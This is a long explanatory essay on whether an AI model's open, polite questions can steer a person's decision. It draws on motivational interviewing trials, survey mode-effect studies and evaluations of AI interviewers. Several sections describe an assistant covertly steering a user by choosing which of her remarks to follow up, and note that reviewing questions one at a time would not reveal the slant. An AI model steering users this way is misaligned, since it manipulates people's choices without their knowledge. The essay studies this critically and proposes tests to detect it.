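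Using the person's own words is just as useful when the subject is the future. If Ana says "frail" and the assistant says "helpless", she may start to judge a different situation, as people did when a survey said "welfare" instead of "assistance to the poor". It also still makes sense to ask open questions before focused ones, because once Ana has seen a list of answers, the assistant can't find out what she would have said without it. Calling one of her answers "mature" or "caring" suggests which choice she should make, so the assistant should be equally warm whether she talks about staying or going.

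An AI system that asks reflection questions should also let people say "I don't know," but for a different reason. A forensic interviewer should accept the answer as a sign that the child has no memory to report, and move on. But if Ana says she doesn't know whether she could live with breaking her promise, she has identified the question she most needs to think about.

Most of the reason for banning new material doesn't apply when an assistant is helping Ana reflect. A forensic interviewer who mentions something the child left out risks creating false evidence, but an assistant that asks Ana what her father wants may remind her of something she would be sorry to have missed. The assistant only needs to wait until she has given her own account, and to say that it is raising something she hadn't mentioned. The rule about sticking to what really happened doesn't apply either, because she can't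 think about next year without imagining it. She hardly needs a practice narrative, and she doesn't need to be tested on the difference between truth and lies.

The table shows part of a conversation with Ana, with the assistant's questions before and after applying the rules that remain.

| What Ana has just said | Original question | Rewritten question |
|---|---|---|
| She has a job offer in another city, and her father is growing frail. | "How worried are you about leaving him on his own?" | "Tell me about the decision, starting wherever you like. It's fine not to know, and please correct me if I get something wrong." |
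| He fell last winter, and she promised her mother she would look after him. | "How long was he lying there before someone found him?" | "You mentioned that he fell. What happened?" |
| He tripped on the back step, and she met him at the hospital. | "It's lovely that you were there for him. Would you feel guilty if it happened again?" | "You also mentioned a promise to your mother. Tell me about that." |
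| She said she would make sure he was all right. Perhaps that needn't mean living nearby. | "But could you really keep that promise from another city?" | "What would keeping it involve, as you see it?" |
| Someone should see him every day, though it wouldn't have to be her. | "That's a very mature way to look at it. So are you leaning towards going?" | "You haven't mentioned what he would like you to do. Do you know, and does it matter to you?" |

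The rewritten questions all follow the rules, but the conversation is still one-sided, because the assistant has asked Ana about the fall, the promise and her father's wishes but never about the job. A forensic interviewer is investigating one event, so it matters little which of the child's words the interviewer picks up first. Ana is weighing two sides, and the sampling model predicts that she will lean towards whichever side the assistant asks her to say more about, even if it uses only her own words. To correct for this, the assistant would have to keep track of what she has mentioned on both sides and ask about the job as much as about her father, for example by saying "You said the job pays better. Tell me about that."

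## What does motivational interviewing show about questions meant to steer?

Counsellors who practise motivational interviewing deliberately draw out only one side of a decision, as an assistant might do by accident with Ana's. The psychologist William Miller described the method in 1983 and developed it with Stephen Rollnick. It is meant for people who are torn about a change, such as a smoker who wants to quit but enjoys smoking. The counsellor asks questions that get the smoker to argue for quitting, instead of making the argument for them.

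Counsellors call anything a client says in favour of the change "change talk", and anything in favour of carrying on as before "sustain talk". "I'm tired of coughing every morning" is change talk, and "a cigarette is the only break I get" is sustain talk.

### How a counsellor steers, turn by turn

Miller and Rose, in *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing*, divide the method into a relational part, which is mainly empathy, and a technical part, which is responding differently to the two kinds of talk. Suppose a smoker makes both of the remarks above. The counsellor can reply with a reflection, which restates something the client has said. "You're tired of the coughing" and "Those breaks matter to you" are both accurate and sympathetic, but the first invites the smoker to say more about the cough and the second to say more about the breaks.

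In *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence*, Dobber, Latour and colleagues (2020) coded 66 sessions in which five Dutch therapists talked with 14 patients with schizophrenia about staying on their medication, and counted what followed each kind of remark. Some replies favoured neither side.

| Therapist's remark | Next reply is change talk | Next reply is sustain talk |
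|---|---|---|
| Question about taking the medication | 69% | 4% |
| Question about not taking it | 8% | 58% |
| Question about both | 36% | 19% |
| Reflection of something in favour of taking it | 74% | 2% |
| Reflection of something against taking it | 5% | 67% |
| Reflection of both | 29% | 24% |

It is hardly surprising that people talk about what they have just been asked about. But these choices add up quickly. Suppose two therapists both open with a question about both sides. The first then reflects whichever side the patient took, and repeats the question if the patient took neither. The second reflects change talk but responds to anything else with a question about taking the medication. The chance that the second therapist's patient replies with change talk is:

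(0.36 × 0.74) + (0.19 × 0.69) + (0.45 × 0.69) = 0.71

The chance of sustain talk is 3%. For the first therapist's patient, the figures are 44% and 22%. After one choice of what to follow up, change talk is therefore twice as common as sustain talk with the first therapist and more than 20 times as common with the second. (This assumes that each reply depends only on the therapist's last remark, which is a simplification.)

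Obvious leading questions worked less well. One therapist asked, "You're sleeping well, aren't you, on these medications?" Dobber and colleagues considered the change talk from such questions too poor to be a likely cause of change. Skilled counsellors therefore have a practical reason to avoid the kind of question that a check for bias would look for.

An experiment shows that counsellors cause some of this difference in talk. Glynn and Moyers (2010), in *Chasing change talk*, had nine psychology graduate students interview 47 undergraduates who were worried about their drinking. The interviewers switched every 12 minutes between drawing out change talk and discussing the drinking more neutrally. The share of change talk was 1.19 standard deviations higher when they tried to draw it out, a large effect.

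### Does the talk change what people do?

Change talk could just be a sign that someone was already motivated. Miller himself raises this objection in *Change Talk and Sustain Talk*. The experiment with undergraduates doesn't rule this out, because it measured what people said but not their later drinking.

*A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018) combined 36 studies with 3,025 participants. Counsellors who kept more closely to the method heard a higher proportion of change talk, but the correlation was only .11. A higher proportion of change talk was in turn correlated with less drinking, drug use or other risky behaviour later, at .16. If both links were causal and the method affected behaviour only through change talk, the correlation between keeping to the method and later behaviour would be only about .02 (.11 × .16). The true effect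 could be larger, because most counsellors in these studies had trained in the same method and may not have differed enough to show it.

The amount of change talk by itself did not predict behaviour, but more sustain talk predicted worse results. For a counsellor, it may therefore matter more to avoid drawing out sustain talk than to draw out change talk. The evidence is mixed, because Moyers, Martin and colleagues (2009) had found a direct link from change talk to drinking in *From in-session behaviors to drinking outcomes*.

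A New Zealand trial published in 2001 by Doug Sellman and colleagues tested the steering more directly. It compared motivational interviewing with counselling that was similarly supportive but did not try to influence the direction of change. Six months later, people given motivational interviewing had lower rates of heavy drinking, while those given the neutral counselling did no better than people who got the usual treatment alone.

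Across many trials, motivational interviewing has modest benefits. Cochrane's *Does motivational interviewing help people reduce their use of alcohol, drugs, or both?* (2023) reviewed 93 trials with 22,776 people. The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean motivational interviewing did better than the comparison, and an asterisk marks a difference that chance could easily explain.

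| Compared with | Straight afterwards | Short term | Medium term | Long term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.12* |
| Usual treatment | −0.14 | 0.07* | 0.12 | 0.06* |
| Assessment and feedback | Not measured | 0.09* | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Another active treatment | 0.07* | 0.05* | 0.08* | 0.03* |

An effect of 0.12 means the average treated person did better than about 55% of the comparison group. The reviewers had at most moderate confidence in these results. The estimate just after treatment, compared with no treatment, is also lower than the 0.79 reported in the 2011 edition, *Motivational interviewing for substance abuse*.

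These results give little support to the idea that skilful questions can make people do almost anything. But giving up alcohol takes months of effort, while Ana only has to send one email to accept or refuse the job, so questions with too little influence to keep someone sober could still settle her decision.

### When a counsellor should stay neutral

Miller (2012) argues in *Equipoise and Equanimity in Motivational Interviewing* that counsellors should decide consciously whether to steer. He would steer someone who injects heroin and methamphetamine, and he is inclined to steer a drunk driver, who endangers others. He would not steer someone deciding whether to have children, and he calls this deliberate neutrality "equipoise". Counsellors are also usually expected to stay neutral when someone is deciding whether to donate an organ.

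For doubtful cases, Miller likes a test suggested by his colleague Terri Moyers. The counsellor imagines a waitress who works ten hours a day and whose taxes help pay the counsellor, and asks whether she would be happy for the counsellor to have no opinion. She would probably want the counsellor to steer the drunk driver, but it is hard to see why she would want Ana steered either way.

One objection to motivational interviewing is that clients can't see the persuasion. A smoker who hears only her own reasons for quitting has nobody to argue with, as she would if someone lectured her. Miller's own account gives this objection some support, since he says people who argue for a position tend to move towards it as long as they don't feel coerced.

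Miller replies that counsellors can influence people without meaning to, so they should learn how it happens. Carl Rogers, who developed a style of counselling that leaves the direction to the client, denied that he favoured certain kinds of statement. In 1966, Charles Truax analysed transcripts of Rogers's sessions and found that Rogers did. Similarly, Miller recalls in *The evolution of motivational interviewing* that trainees interrupted a demonstration to ask why he had chosen a particular question, which made him aware of rules he had been following without knowing it. He also stresses that the client makes the final decision.

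This is a good argument for paying attention to influence, but it doesn't justify keeping quiet about it. Someone who goes to a clinic for help with smoking knows what the clinic hopes for, and a counsellor could say, "I'm going to ask mostly about your reasons for quitting." Ana has no such understanding with her assistant. She would have good reason to mind if she learned that it had asked follow-up questions only about her reasons for going.

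### What balance does to undecided people

For counsellors who want to stay neutral, Miller recommends a decisional balance, in which they explore the reasons for and against each option equally. Benjamin Franklin described a version in a 1772 letter. He listed the reasons for and against in two columns, then crossed out those that cancelled each other. He spread the listing over several days because different reasons came to mind at different times. The sampling model starts from the same observation.

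Counsellors once used the decisional balance exercise to encourage change, but it seems to work badly for that purpose. In a 2006 trial with 509 heavy-drinking students, motivational interviewing reduced drinking compared with a control group. *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown* reports that a version with the exercise added showed no such advantage after a month. The researchers noted that the exercise had reminded students of what they liked about drinking. This doesn't prove that the exercise did harm, because one version can beat a control group when the other doesn't, even if the two versions don't differ reliably from each other.

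Four experiments by Gergana Nenkov and Peter Gollwitzer, published in 2012, give clearer evidence. Considering the good and bad consequences of pursuing a goal made undecided people less committed to it, but made people who had already decided to pursue it more committed. The researchers thought the people who had already decided were defending their decision. A review of such studies up to 2012 concluded that counsellors should not use a decisional balance to promote change in ambivalent people, though it suits a counsellor who wants to stay neutral.

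For Ana, less commitment to moving isn't a failure, because nobody has decided that she should move. But exploring both options equally may still favour one of them. If it leaves her undecided until the company's deadline passes, she will stay without having chosen to, so a neutral assistant should also ask what will happen if she doesn't decide.

### Language models as counsellors

In *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (2025), Ali, Mahmood and colleagues tested a chatbot based on GPT-4o with 106 smokers, most of whom had little confidence that they could quit. Clinicians helped write its prompt, and the typical conversation took 19 minutes. Average confidence rose from 2.8 out of 10 before the conversation to 4.5 a week later. The importance people gave to quitting rose by half a point, and their readiness to quit did not clearly change.

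The study had no control group. People chosen for unusually low scores tend to score higher the next time anyway, and these participants were paid, so they may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The rise in confidence is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot worked.

The evidence that it followed the method is better. Another GPT-4o system classified 98% of its remarks as consistent with motivational interviewing, compared with 92% in a collection of good human demonstrations. The second system's ratings agreed substantially with those of four human raters on a sample of ten transcripts. Change talk made up 59% of participants' statements for or against change, compared with 53% in the human demonstrations.

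However, the 98% measures the chatbot's style more than the direction in which it steered people. Ali and colleagues counted all questions as consistent with the method, so "What do you enjoy about smoking?" would have counted too. An equally polite chatbot that drew out reasons to keep smoking might have scored almost as well.

Other scales do measure direction. *MIThinker*, a 2026 system for counselling chatbots, comes with a five-point scale for cultivating change talk. A counsellor with no preference for change talk gets the lowest score, and one who makes "a marked and consistent effort" to strengthen it gets the highest. The scale therefore rewards skill at steering, and a model that treats both sides equally scores lowest.

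Later studies also suggest that models can use the techniques. In *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?* (2025), a chatbot for people torn about their diet used the techniques about as well as human counsellors, though it gave more affirmations and relied less on reflections. *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models matched or exceeded trained therapists when tested on transcripts of real sessions, but it recommends testing them in simulated conversations before any trial with patients. *Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* (2026) had 18 adults role-play sessions with a chatbot and a human coach. Tests like these can't show whether a model that sounds like a good counsellor changes what people do.

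### The same method with Ana

The table shows how an assistant might use the method to draw out Ana's reasons to move, next to a neutral version.

| What Ana has just said | Drawing out reasons to move | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| She has a job offer in another city, and her father is growing frail. | "What appeals to you about the job?" | "What appeals to you about the job, and what appeals to you about staying?" |
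| The work sounds more interesting, but she would see less of her father. | "More interesting work. Tell me about that." | "More interesting work, but less time with your father. Tell me about each." |
| Her present job is dull. She could visit him every other weekend, though she'd worry in between. | "How would those weekends work?" | "What would those weekends be like, and the days in between?" |
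| They could cook together, and a carer could come in. She still feels bound by her promise to her mother. | "So the new work interests you, and you have a plan for visits and a carer. Where does that leave you?" | "So the new work interests you, and you have a plan for visits and a carer. You'd also worry, and you feel bound by your promise. Where does that leave you?" |

The questions in the middle column are open and polite. They contain no loaded words and introduce nothing Ana hasn't mentioned. But each one leaves out half of what she said, and by the end her worry and her promise have disappeared from the summary.

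A reviewer who saw the questions one at a time might even prefer the steering version. Three of the neutral questions are double-barrelled, meaning they ask two things at once. Survey designers advise against this because people may answer only one part. The assistant could fix this by asking about the job and then about staying, but each question would look one-sided when read alone.

### A slant that no single question shows

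This research predicts that an assistant can steer people using only open, polite questions that aren't leading, and that checking each question on its own won't reveal the steering. To test this, researchers could randomly assign people facing a choice like Ana's to one of three assistants. One would ask follow-up questions only about what people say in favour of moving, another only about what they say in favour of staying, and the third about both equally. None would ask leading questions or introduce new content. Raters would judge each question separately for bias, without knowing which assistant asked it.

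If the prediction is right, the raters will find about as little bias in the two steering assistants' questions as in the neutral one's, but people's leanings after the conversation will differ depending on which steering assistant they talked to. The researchers should also record what people eventually do, since counsellors have found it much easier to change what clients say than what they do.

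Reading whole conversations would help, but one conversation is not enough to prove a slant. If a fair assistant follows up four of Ana's remarks and is equally likely to choose either side each time, then in about one conversation out of 16, all four follow-ups will favour moving. That is about 63 conversations in 1,000, so if the developer found 400, they would know that the assistant was steering.

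## Do people answer a machine as they answer a person?

A counsellor can steer someone only by following up on what that person has said. Suppose part of Ana would be relieved to live too far away for the neighbours to ring her when her father falls. She might not admit this to a counsellor, let alone to a friend who knows him. If she does admit it to an assistant, it can ask her about the relief, and the conversation may take a direction it would not have taken with a person.

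Social desirability is the tendency to give answers that make one look good. Survey researchers measure it by comparing the answers some people give to sensitive questions from an interviewer with the answers others give on their own.

### Admitting things to a computer

*Asking Sensitive Questions* (Tourangeau and Smith, 1996) describes a survey of 339 adults aged 18 to 45 in and around Chicago. An interviewer read the questions to a random third of them and typed in the answers. Another third read the questions on a laptop and typed their own answers, and the rest did the same while a recorded voice read the questions through earphones. The interviewer stayed in the room with all three groups, but had instructions not to look at the screen while people typed their own answers.

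| What people reported | To an interviewer | On a laptop | On a laptop with a recorded voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ever using marijuana | 44.8% | 58.0% | 66.3% |
| Using marijuana in the past year | 16.2% | 16.1% | 26.1% |
| Ever using cocaine | 11.3% | 11.4% | 20.4% |
| Oral sex in the past five years | 51.5% | 64.6% | 75.3% |

Chance could explain the differences for cocaine and for marijuana in the past year, but not the other two.

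The counts of sexual partners suggest that people didn't exaggerate when nobody was watching. Men and women should report about the same total number of opposite-sex partners, yet men consistently report more. The gap was widest when an interviewer asked. Women reported more partners on a laptop than to an interviewer, while men reported about the same number or fewer.

This pattern was much stronger among people who had just given their opinion of disapproving statements, such as "Casual sexual relations are unwise and often dangerous." A human listener may therefore affect answers most after a question has brought up a moral standard. If Ana is asked whether grown children should live near a frail parent, and then how she feels about leaving, she will probably find it harder to admit her relief to a person than to a machine.

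Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008), in *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, randomly assigned recent university graduates to answer questions about the good and bad parts of their academic past with a telephone interviewer, on an automated phone call or on a web form. They then compared the answers with university records. People revealed more and answered more accurately on the web than with an interviewer, and the automated call came in between.

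People may also report more satisfaction with their family when speaking to an interviewer than when answering on the web. According to ICMA's *social desirability bias and mode effect*, a Pew comparison found that the share of people who said they were satisfied with their family was 18 percentage points higher by phone than on the web.

People still seem to be influenced by the question when they answer in private. Tourangeau and Smith also varied the answer choices for reporting the number of sexual partners. One list ran from 0 to "5 or more", and the other from 0 to "100 or more". People who saw the higher list reported an average of 3.4 partners in the past year, compared with 1.4 for the lower list. The lists made much less difference when an interviewer asked the questions. The pattern was uneven and the groups were small, but it suggests that someone typing alone can be both franker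 and easier to influence than someone talking to a person.

### Believing that nobody is listening

Typing on a laptop differs from talking to an interviewer in many ways, so Gratch, Lucas and colleagues (2014), in *It's Only a Computer*, isolated the effect of believing that the interviewer is a machine. They recruited 239 people through Craigslist to talk to an animated interviewer on a screen. They told a random half that software controlled it, and the other half that a person in another room controlled it and could see and hear them. In both groups, software ran some of the interviews and a person ran the others.

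People who believed they were talking to software reported less fear of revealing things about themselves and less effort to make a good impression. Whether software or a person actually ran the interview made no difference to either. Gale Lucas was the lead author of a journal article that seems to describe the same experiment. Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* quotes the article's explanation: "the sense that no one is observing or judging". USC Today, the university's news site, reports that people were also more honest about their symptoms.

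The evidence is weaker than the random assignment suggests, because the researchers analyzed only 154 of the 239 people. Those they left out included people who didn't believe what they were told about the interviewer. People who suspect that a human is controlling the interviewer may talk more or less freely than the rest.

### When the machine talks back

Unlike a web form, an assistant replies, and it may sound interested and sympathetic. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 study by Rhim and colleagues in which people told a more conversational chatbot more about themselves, but also gave slightly more answers that made them look good. Someone could therefore tell a friendly assistant more than they would put on a form and still leave out what embarrasses them most.

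In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI voice model interviewed 15 students about their use of AI, and a researcher then asked them about the experience. Five said they had felt more comfortable or more willing to share because they didn't feel observed or judged, even though a researcher was on the call throughout. But one student "didn't feel the need to delve deeper" into every answer. Without a human interviewer, people may worry less about being judged but also feel less obliged to explain themselves.

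Another concern was who else might have access to the conversation. One student was uneasy that everything passing through the system was monitored. Another said that an interview by AI suggests a company "didn't have time to sit down". These remarks can't show how common such feelings are, and the students were speaking to a researcher who had helped build the system.

An assistant's memory could also affect how much people confide in it. Gratch and colleagues quote an older explanation that people confide in computers because their answers seem to "disappear" into the machine. Ana would be unlikely to keep that impression if the assistant began a conversation with "Last month you said you'd be relieved to live further away." The advantage found with laptops and web forms may therefore be smaller for an assistant that remembers. But Ana might also confide more in an assistant that already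 knows her situation, since she wouldn't have to explain it again. Neither Gratch and colleagues' experiment nor the student interviews varied whether the machine remembered people or which company would keep their words.

### How much people say

In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 1,800 American adults in a chat window in July 2024, asking about the country's most important problem, the economy, news sources and jobs. A random third got no follow-up questions. For another third, a chatbot could follow each question with one probe, which asked for more on the answer just given. For the rest, the chatbot put each answer into a category and asked whether the category was right.

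Probes made people's answers about national problems and the economy more specific and better explained, according to coders who didn't know which group each person was in. The answers did not become more relevant or complete, or more varied in vocabulary, and the words people added were much like those other people used. The probes may therefore have more often led people to explain a point they had already made than to raise a new one.

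The burden on respondents was small. With probes, the survey took about six minutes instead of three, and the dropout rate at the first question was 2 to 3 percentage points higher. Those who finished rated the survey slightly less easy, less satisfying and more frustrating, with differences of less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In an earlier experiment with 1,200 people, Barari, Slowinski and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Can Enhance Survey Interviews*, also found more specific answers, but no improvement among people using phones.

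Those experiments compared a chatbot with a survey that asked no follow-ups, whereas *Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) compared one with human interviewers. The researchers randomly assigned 41 university students to a text chat with either a small language model or one of two human interviewers, and told the students which they would be chatting with. The human interviewers had some training and experience but were not experts. The interviews covered times when the students had needed help with their studies. The table gives averages per interview.

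| | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 31 | 14 |
| Length of each answer | 112 characters | 150 characters |
| Total text from the student | 3,244 characters | 1,968 characters |
| Time to produce the next question | 3 seconds | 39 seconds |
| Specificity of answers, from 1 to 5 | 3.6 | 3.8 |

The students wrote 65% more for the AI because it asked more than twice as many questions in about the same time. Their individual answers were, if anything, shorter, though the differences in length and specificity could be due to chance. A conversation with Ana might likewise be long only because the assistant asks questions quickly. Asking at that rate would also give the assistant about twice as many chances to influence her through its wording.

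Students could press a button to skip a question. Five of the 20 who talked to the AI used it, 22 times in all, but none of the 21 who talked to a person did. Those five may have found it easier to refuse a machine, or they may have grown tired of its follow-up questions. If refusing a machine is easier, Ana has some protection against questions she dislikes, but the assistant can't learn from a skip alone what was wrong with the question.

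The AI interviewer that Zhang and colleagues studied asked for more detail or an example in only 4.9% of its 428 turns, whereas Barari and colleagues' chatbot probed almost every answer. Zhang's interviewer was instructed to ask one question at a time, but more than a quarter of its turns with a question included at least two, and students often answered only the first. If an assistant asks Ana in one turn what appeals to her about the job and how her father would cope, she may therefore answer only the question about the job.

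Newer models may ask better questions than the older ones used in these studies. People's willingness to accept what a chatbot tells them about themselves is less likely to have changed.

### Accepting the wrong label

People in the group that had to confirm the chatbot's categories almost always said yes. Three human coders later read a sample of 100 answers to each question and agreed with the chatbot much less often. The table shows how many of the chatbot's labels each accepted.

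| What the label described | Accepted by respondents | Accepted by coders |
|---|---|---|
| Most important problem | 96% | 80% |
| Positive or negative view of the economy | 96% | 91% |
| Reason for that view | 96% | 67% |
| Preferred news source | 93% | 61% |
| Main occupation | 92% | 78% |

If the coders were right, people accepted most of the wrong labels. Coders rejected 33% of the labels for the reasons behind people's views of the economy, while respondents rejected 4%, so at most about one in eight people with a wrong label could have objected to it. Coders also thought that 10% to 40% of answers, depending on the question, belonged in "None of the above", which fewer than 5% of respondents chose.

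Barari and colleagues attribute the gap to acquiescence, which is probably part of the explanation. But respondents also know what they meant, so someone who writes only "prices" while thinking of rent can rightly accept the label "housing" when a coder would reject it. The researchers can't separate the two explanations because they didn't deliberately give anyone a wrong label. The experiment proposed earlier, in which an assistant swaps a person's top two priorities, could separate them.

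Much like this chatbot, an assistant that says to Ana, "So family comes first for you, is that right?" replaces her words with a shorter label and asks her to approve it. The survey respondents could check a label against something they knew, such as their own job. Ana may have no ranking of her priorities to check the label against, and "family comes first" also makes her look good, so she should find it harder to reject. But she has more reason to correct a mistake than someone filling in a survey for an online panel.

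When respondents rejected a label, they often chose a similar one, such as "inflation" instead of "jobs", so the chatbot was seldom far wrong. But a label that is nearly right could still mislead an assistant helping Ana. Like the "family" button, a broad label can cover several reasons, and if she approves it, the assistant may ask next about the wrong one.

### Frank answers and settled views

Ana may talk openly to an assistant, but the evidence from university records can't show that she is telling it what she has thought all along. A graduate's marks exist before anyone asks about them, so privacy can help the graduate report them truthfully. Ana's relief may be just as real, but she may never have considered whether it outweighs her promise until the assistant asks. In that case, she has no earlier judgment to hide or reveal.

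Longer answers don't solve this problem. If the assistant asks why she would be relieved, Ana will probably find a reason, but she may be working it out as she types. The assistant can also add to her view without noticing. In one of the interviews that Zhang and colleagues analysed, a student said that companies might use AI to train new employees. The AI replied that this "could definitely speed up learning processes", which the student hadn't claimed. (A later section covers experiments that measured whether AI interviews changed people's opinions.)

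An assistant might also give an admission too much weight, because an embarrassing statement can sound more truthful than an easy one. Ana's relief at the idea of going could be a passing thought after a bad week, while her wish to keep her promise has lasted for years. The assistant can ask how often she feels that relief before treating it as a reason to go.

### Predictions for an assistant

This research predicts that people will tell an assistant more than they would tell a person, so the assistant will have more to draw on when it asks its next question. That could make the question either less or more influential. In the sampling model, each question has less influence when more considerations come to mind. But if the assistant asks about the one thing Ana has never told anyone else, the rest of the conversation may be about that.

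Researchers could test this by having the same assistant ask the same opening questions of people facing a choice like Ana's. They would truthfully tell a random third that nobody is reading live and that researchers will see the replies only later, without names. Another third would know that a researcher is reading every message as it arrives. Like the first group, the rest would have no live reader, but they would know that the assistant will remember the conversation and return to it the following week. Coders would then count the reasons each person gave and mark any that the person might be ashamed of.

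If the prediction is right, people without a live reader will give more of these unflattering reasons. If people whose conversation the assistant will remember hold back as much as those with a live reader, the assistant's memory has removed the advantage of having no live reader.

The researchers could then take everyone who gave both an unflattering reason for moving and an ordinary one, such as better pay. The assistant would ask a random half about the unflattering reason and the rest about the ordinary one, and everyone would then say which way they were leaning. Both reasons favour moving, so any difference between the groups would come from the kind of reason the assistant asked about. If people lean further towards moving after discussing the unflattering reason, their openness has given the assistant more influence over them.

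## Which questions do language models ask when the choice is theirs?

If Ana admits that she would be relieved to move away, an assistant can ask next about the relief, her father or the job, and it can phrase each question in many ways. Survey experiments suggest that both the topic and the wording could change her answer, but they can't show which ones a language model chooses. Most of the evidence on that comes from AI interviewers, which researchers build to collect people's views, not to help them decide. Like an assistant, though, an interviewer has to base its next question on what someone has just said.

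### How often the wording is leading

In *SparkMe*, Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026) had two AI interviewers talk to 70 people from seven professions about AI at work. Each interviewed 35. Their system, also called SparkMe, plans ahead by simulating how the conversation might continue. The other, MimiTalk, uses one model to ask the questions and another to supervise it. The researchers defined a leading question as one that introduces new content, contains a presupposition or evaluates the person's answer.

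Another language model then graded the questions from 1 to 3. A 1 meant the question pointed to a specific answer and the reply might not have been the person's own. A 2 meant the question nudged the person but the reply showed no sign of it, and a 3 meant the question was not leading. SparkMe averaged 2.96 and MimiTalk 2.97. If these are averages over all questions, at most about 4% of SparkMe's questions and 3% of MimiTalk's were leading.

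The grades are doubtful. Only five questions got a 1, the lowest grade. In one of them, the interviewer said it was "interesting that prompt writing has become an important skill for you" before asking how this had changed the person's work. Anugraha and colleagues call this question largely open-ended and its guidance mild, which doesn't fit a 1. They compared automated judges' assessments of how well an interview covered its topics with people's assessments, but that comparison doesn't measure how many leading questions the judge missed.

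Five experts with PhDs also read 20 of the transcripts and rated, from 1 to 5, how well the questions avoided imposing the interviewer's assumptions. SparkMe averaged 3.75 and MimiTalk 4.20, where 3 means occasional mildly leading wording and 4 means rare borderline cases. With ten transcripts per system, chance could explain the difference, and the experts agreed only moderately. But the experts also described MimiTalk's questions as shorter and more neutral, and some of SparkMe's as long, multi-part or heavily framed. They rated SparkMe more than a point higher for following up on what people said and for drawing out useful detail. An interviewer that engages closely with an answer may have more chances to add its own interpretation.

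One of SparkMe's trial interviews, with a simulated legal worker, shows how that could happen. While planning, the system generated an imaginary reply in which the worker used AI "to stress-test my own assumptions". The interviewer then suggested thinking of AI as "a kind of 'stress test'" and asked how the worker designed its use to get the most insight. The worker answered, "I treat AI as a deliberate stress test for my own reasoning." Anyone reading only the answer would credit the worker with the idea. The worker was also a language model, and a person might have resisted the suggestion. But Ana could just as easily adopt an assistant's phrase for her situation.

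### One model, five interviewers

*InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) provides a better check on the judging. The team ran five AI interviewers, including SparkMe and MimiTalk, on three topics: weight management, Asian American identity and politics, and AI in office work. Each interviewer spoke with 30 people per topic, 450 in all, and the team repeated the studies with simulated participants. A language model counted the leading questions. On 100 excerpts, its labels agreed with the typical label of three experienced researchers about as well as the three agreed with one another (.70 and .68, where 1 is perfect agreement). So the automated count is roughly as good as a human one, though even experienced researchers often disagree about what is leading.

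The average number of leading questions in the simulated studies correlated at .98 with the number in the human studies, so some of the 15 combinations must have consistently produced more leading questions than others. Every interviewer used the same model, GPT-5.4 mini, so the variation must come mostly from the topics and from the instructions and planning that developers built around the model. A rate measured for one interviewer therefore can't be treated as a property of its model.

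The correlation was still .93 when a very small model played the participants, so developers could probably compare designs cheaply before anyone like Ana uses them. But simulated participants can't show how a leading question affects people. Ivey and colleagues instructed the simulated participants with poor memories to often accept details that a question presupposed, so any such effect in the simulation comes from those instructions.

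### Are people any better?

Shen, Singhal and Breaux (2025), in *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation*, compared GPT-4o with trained interviewers asking people what they want from software, such as an app for finding apartments. They took 20 follow-up questions from real interviews and had GPT-4o write its own question from the conversation that preceded each one. One group of raters saw the human questions and another saw the model's.

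The raters judged GPT-4o's questions no worse than the human ones for relevance, clarity and how informative an answer they would encourage. In a second experiment, GPT-4o had instructions to avoid a common interviewing mistake, and its questions scored higher than the human ones.

These criteria come from Grice's maxims, and a leading question can meet all of them. "How would your father cope?" is relevant and clear, and would probably get an informative answer from Ana. So although the experiments give no reason to think GPT-4o is a clumsier questioner than a trained person, they don't show which of them is more neutral.

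### What is worth asking about?

An assistant can phrase every question neutrally and still choose a slanted set of topics. De Lima and Yang (2026) studied the choice of topics on its own in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*. They point out that a recruiter can settle one yes-or-no matter by asking job candidates whether they would relocate, or by asking whether they prefer coffee to tea, but cares far more about the first answer.

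The researchers tested 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on short arguments that people wrote about 71 controversial topics. They took two arguments from each topic and paired each of these 142 arguments with all 71 topics. For each of the 10,082 pairs, they asked each model whether the argument gave information worth pursuing if the aim was to learn about that topic. The model could answer "Yes", "No" or "Uncertain", and its score was the probability it gave to "Yes".

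One argument warned that a multi-party system could make it harder to pass policies. Every model scored it .84 or higher for its original topic, whether to adopt such a system. For the topic of opposing collectivism, the largest Llama model scored it 1.00, while all three Qwen models scored it about zero.

Most correlations between two models' scores were between .20 and .60. Scores from the same developer's models were not always more strongly correlated. The three Qwen models correlated with one another at only .28 to .37, while a Llama model and a Mistral model correlated at .60. If the same is true of assistants, a developer who upgrades to a larger model in the same family could change what the assistant asks Ana about without changing its instructions.

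De Lima and Yang then simulated whole conversations to see whether such differences add up:

1. The model scores seven views that the respondent might hold.
2. The system picks the view with the highest score, which stands for asking about it.
3. A simulated respondent confirms the view or doesn't, with equal probability.
4. The system offers seven more views, four on the topic it has just chosen and three on other topics.

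Each conversation had 100 rounds. The table shows the averages for four of the models and for a system that picked at random.

| Scores from | Different topics covered | Picks in a row on one topic | Rounds that changed topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 23.4 | 3.35 | 30% |
| Llama 3B | 27.2 | 2.83 | 35% |
| Random choice | 32.9 | 2.34 | 42% |
| Llama 70B | 39.6 | 1.96 | 50% |
| Qwen 14B | 44.7 | 1.76 | 56% |

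Qwen 14B covered nearly twice as many topics as Phi-4-mini, though both models chose from the same views by the same rule and had no instructions about how many topics to cover.

The rule also exaggerates small differences. Suppose a model scores Ana's worry about her father at .71 and her interest in the job at .70. A system that always picks the highest score will ask about her father first, both for Ana and for everyone else who wrote what she did. Real assistants usually choose their words with some randomness, which would reduce this effect.

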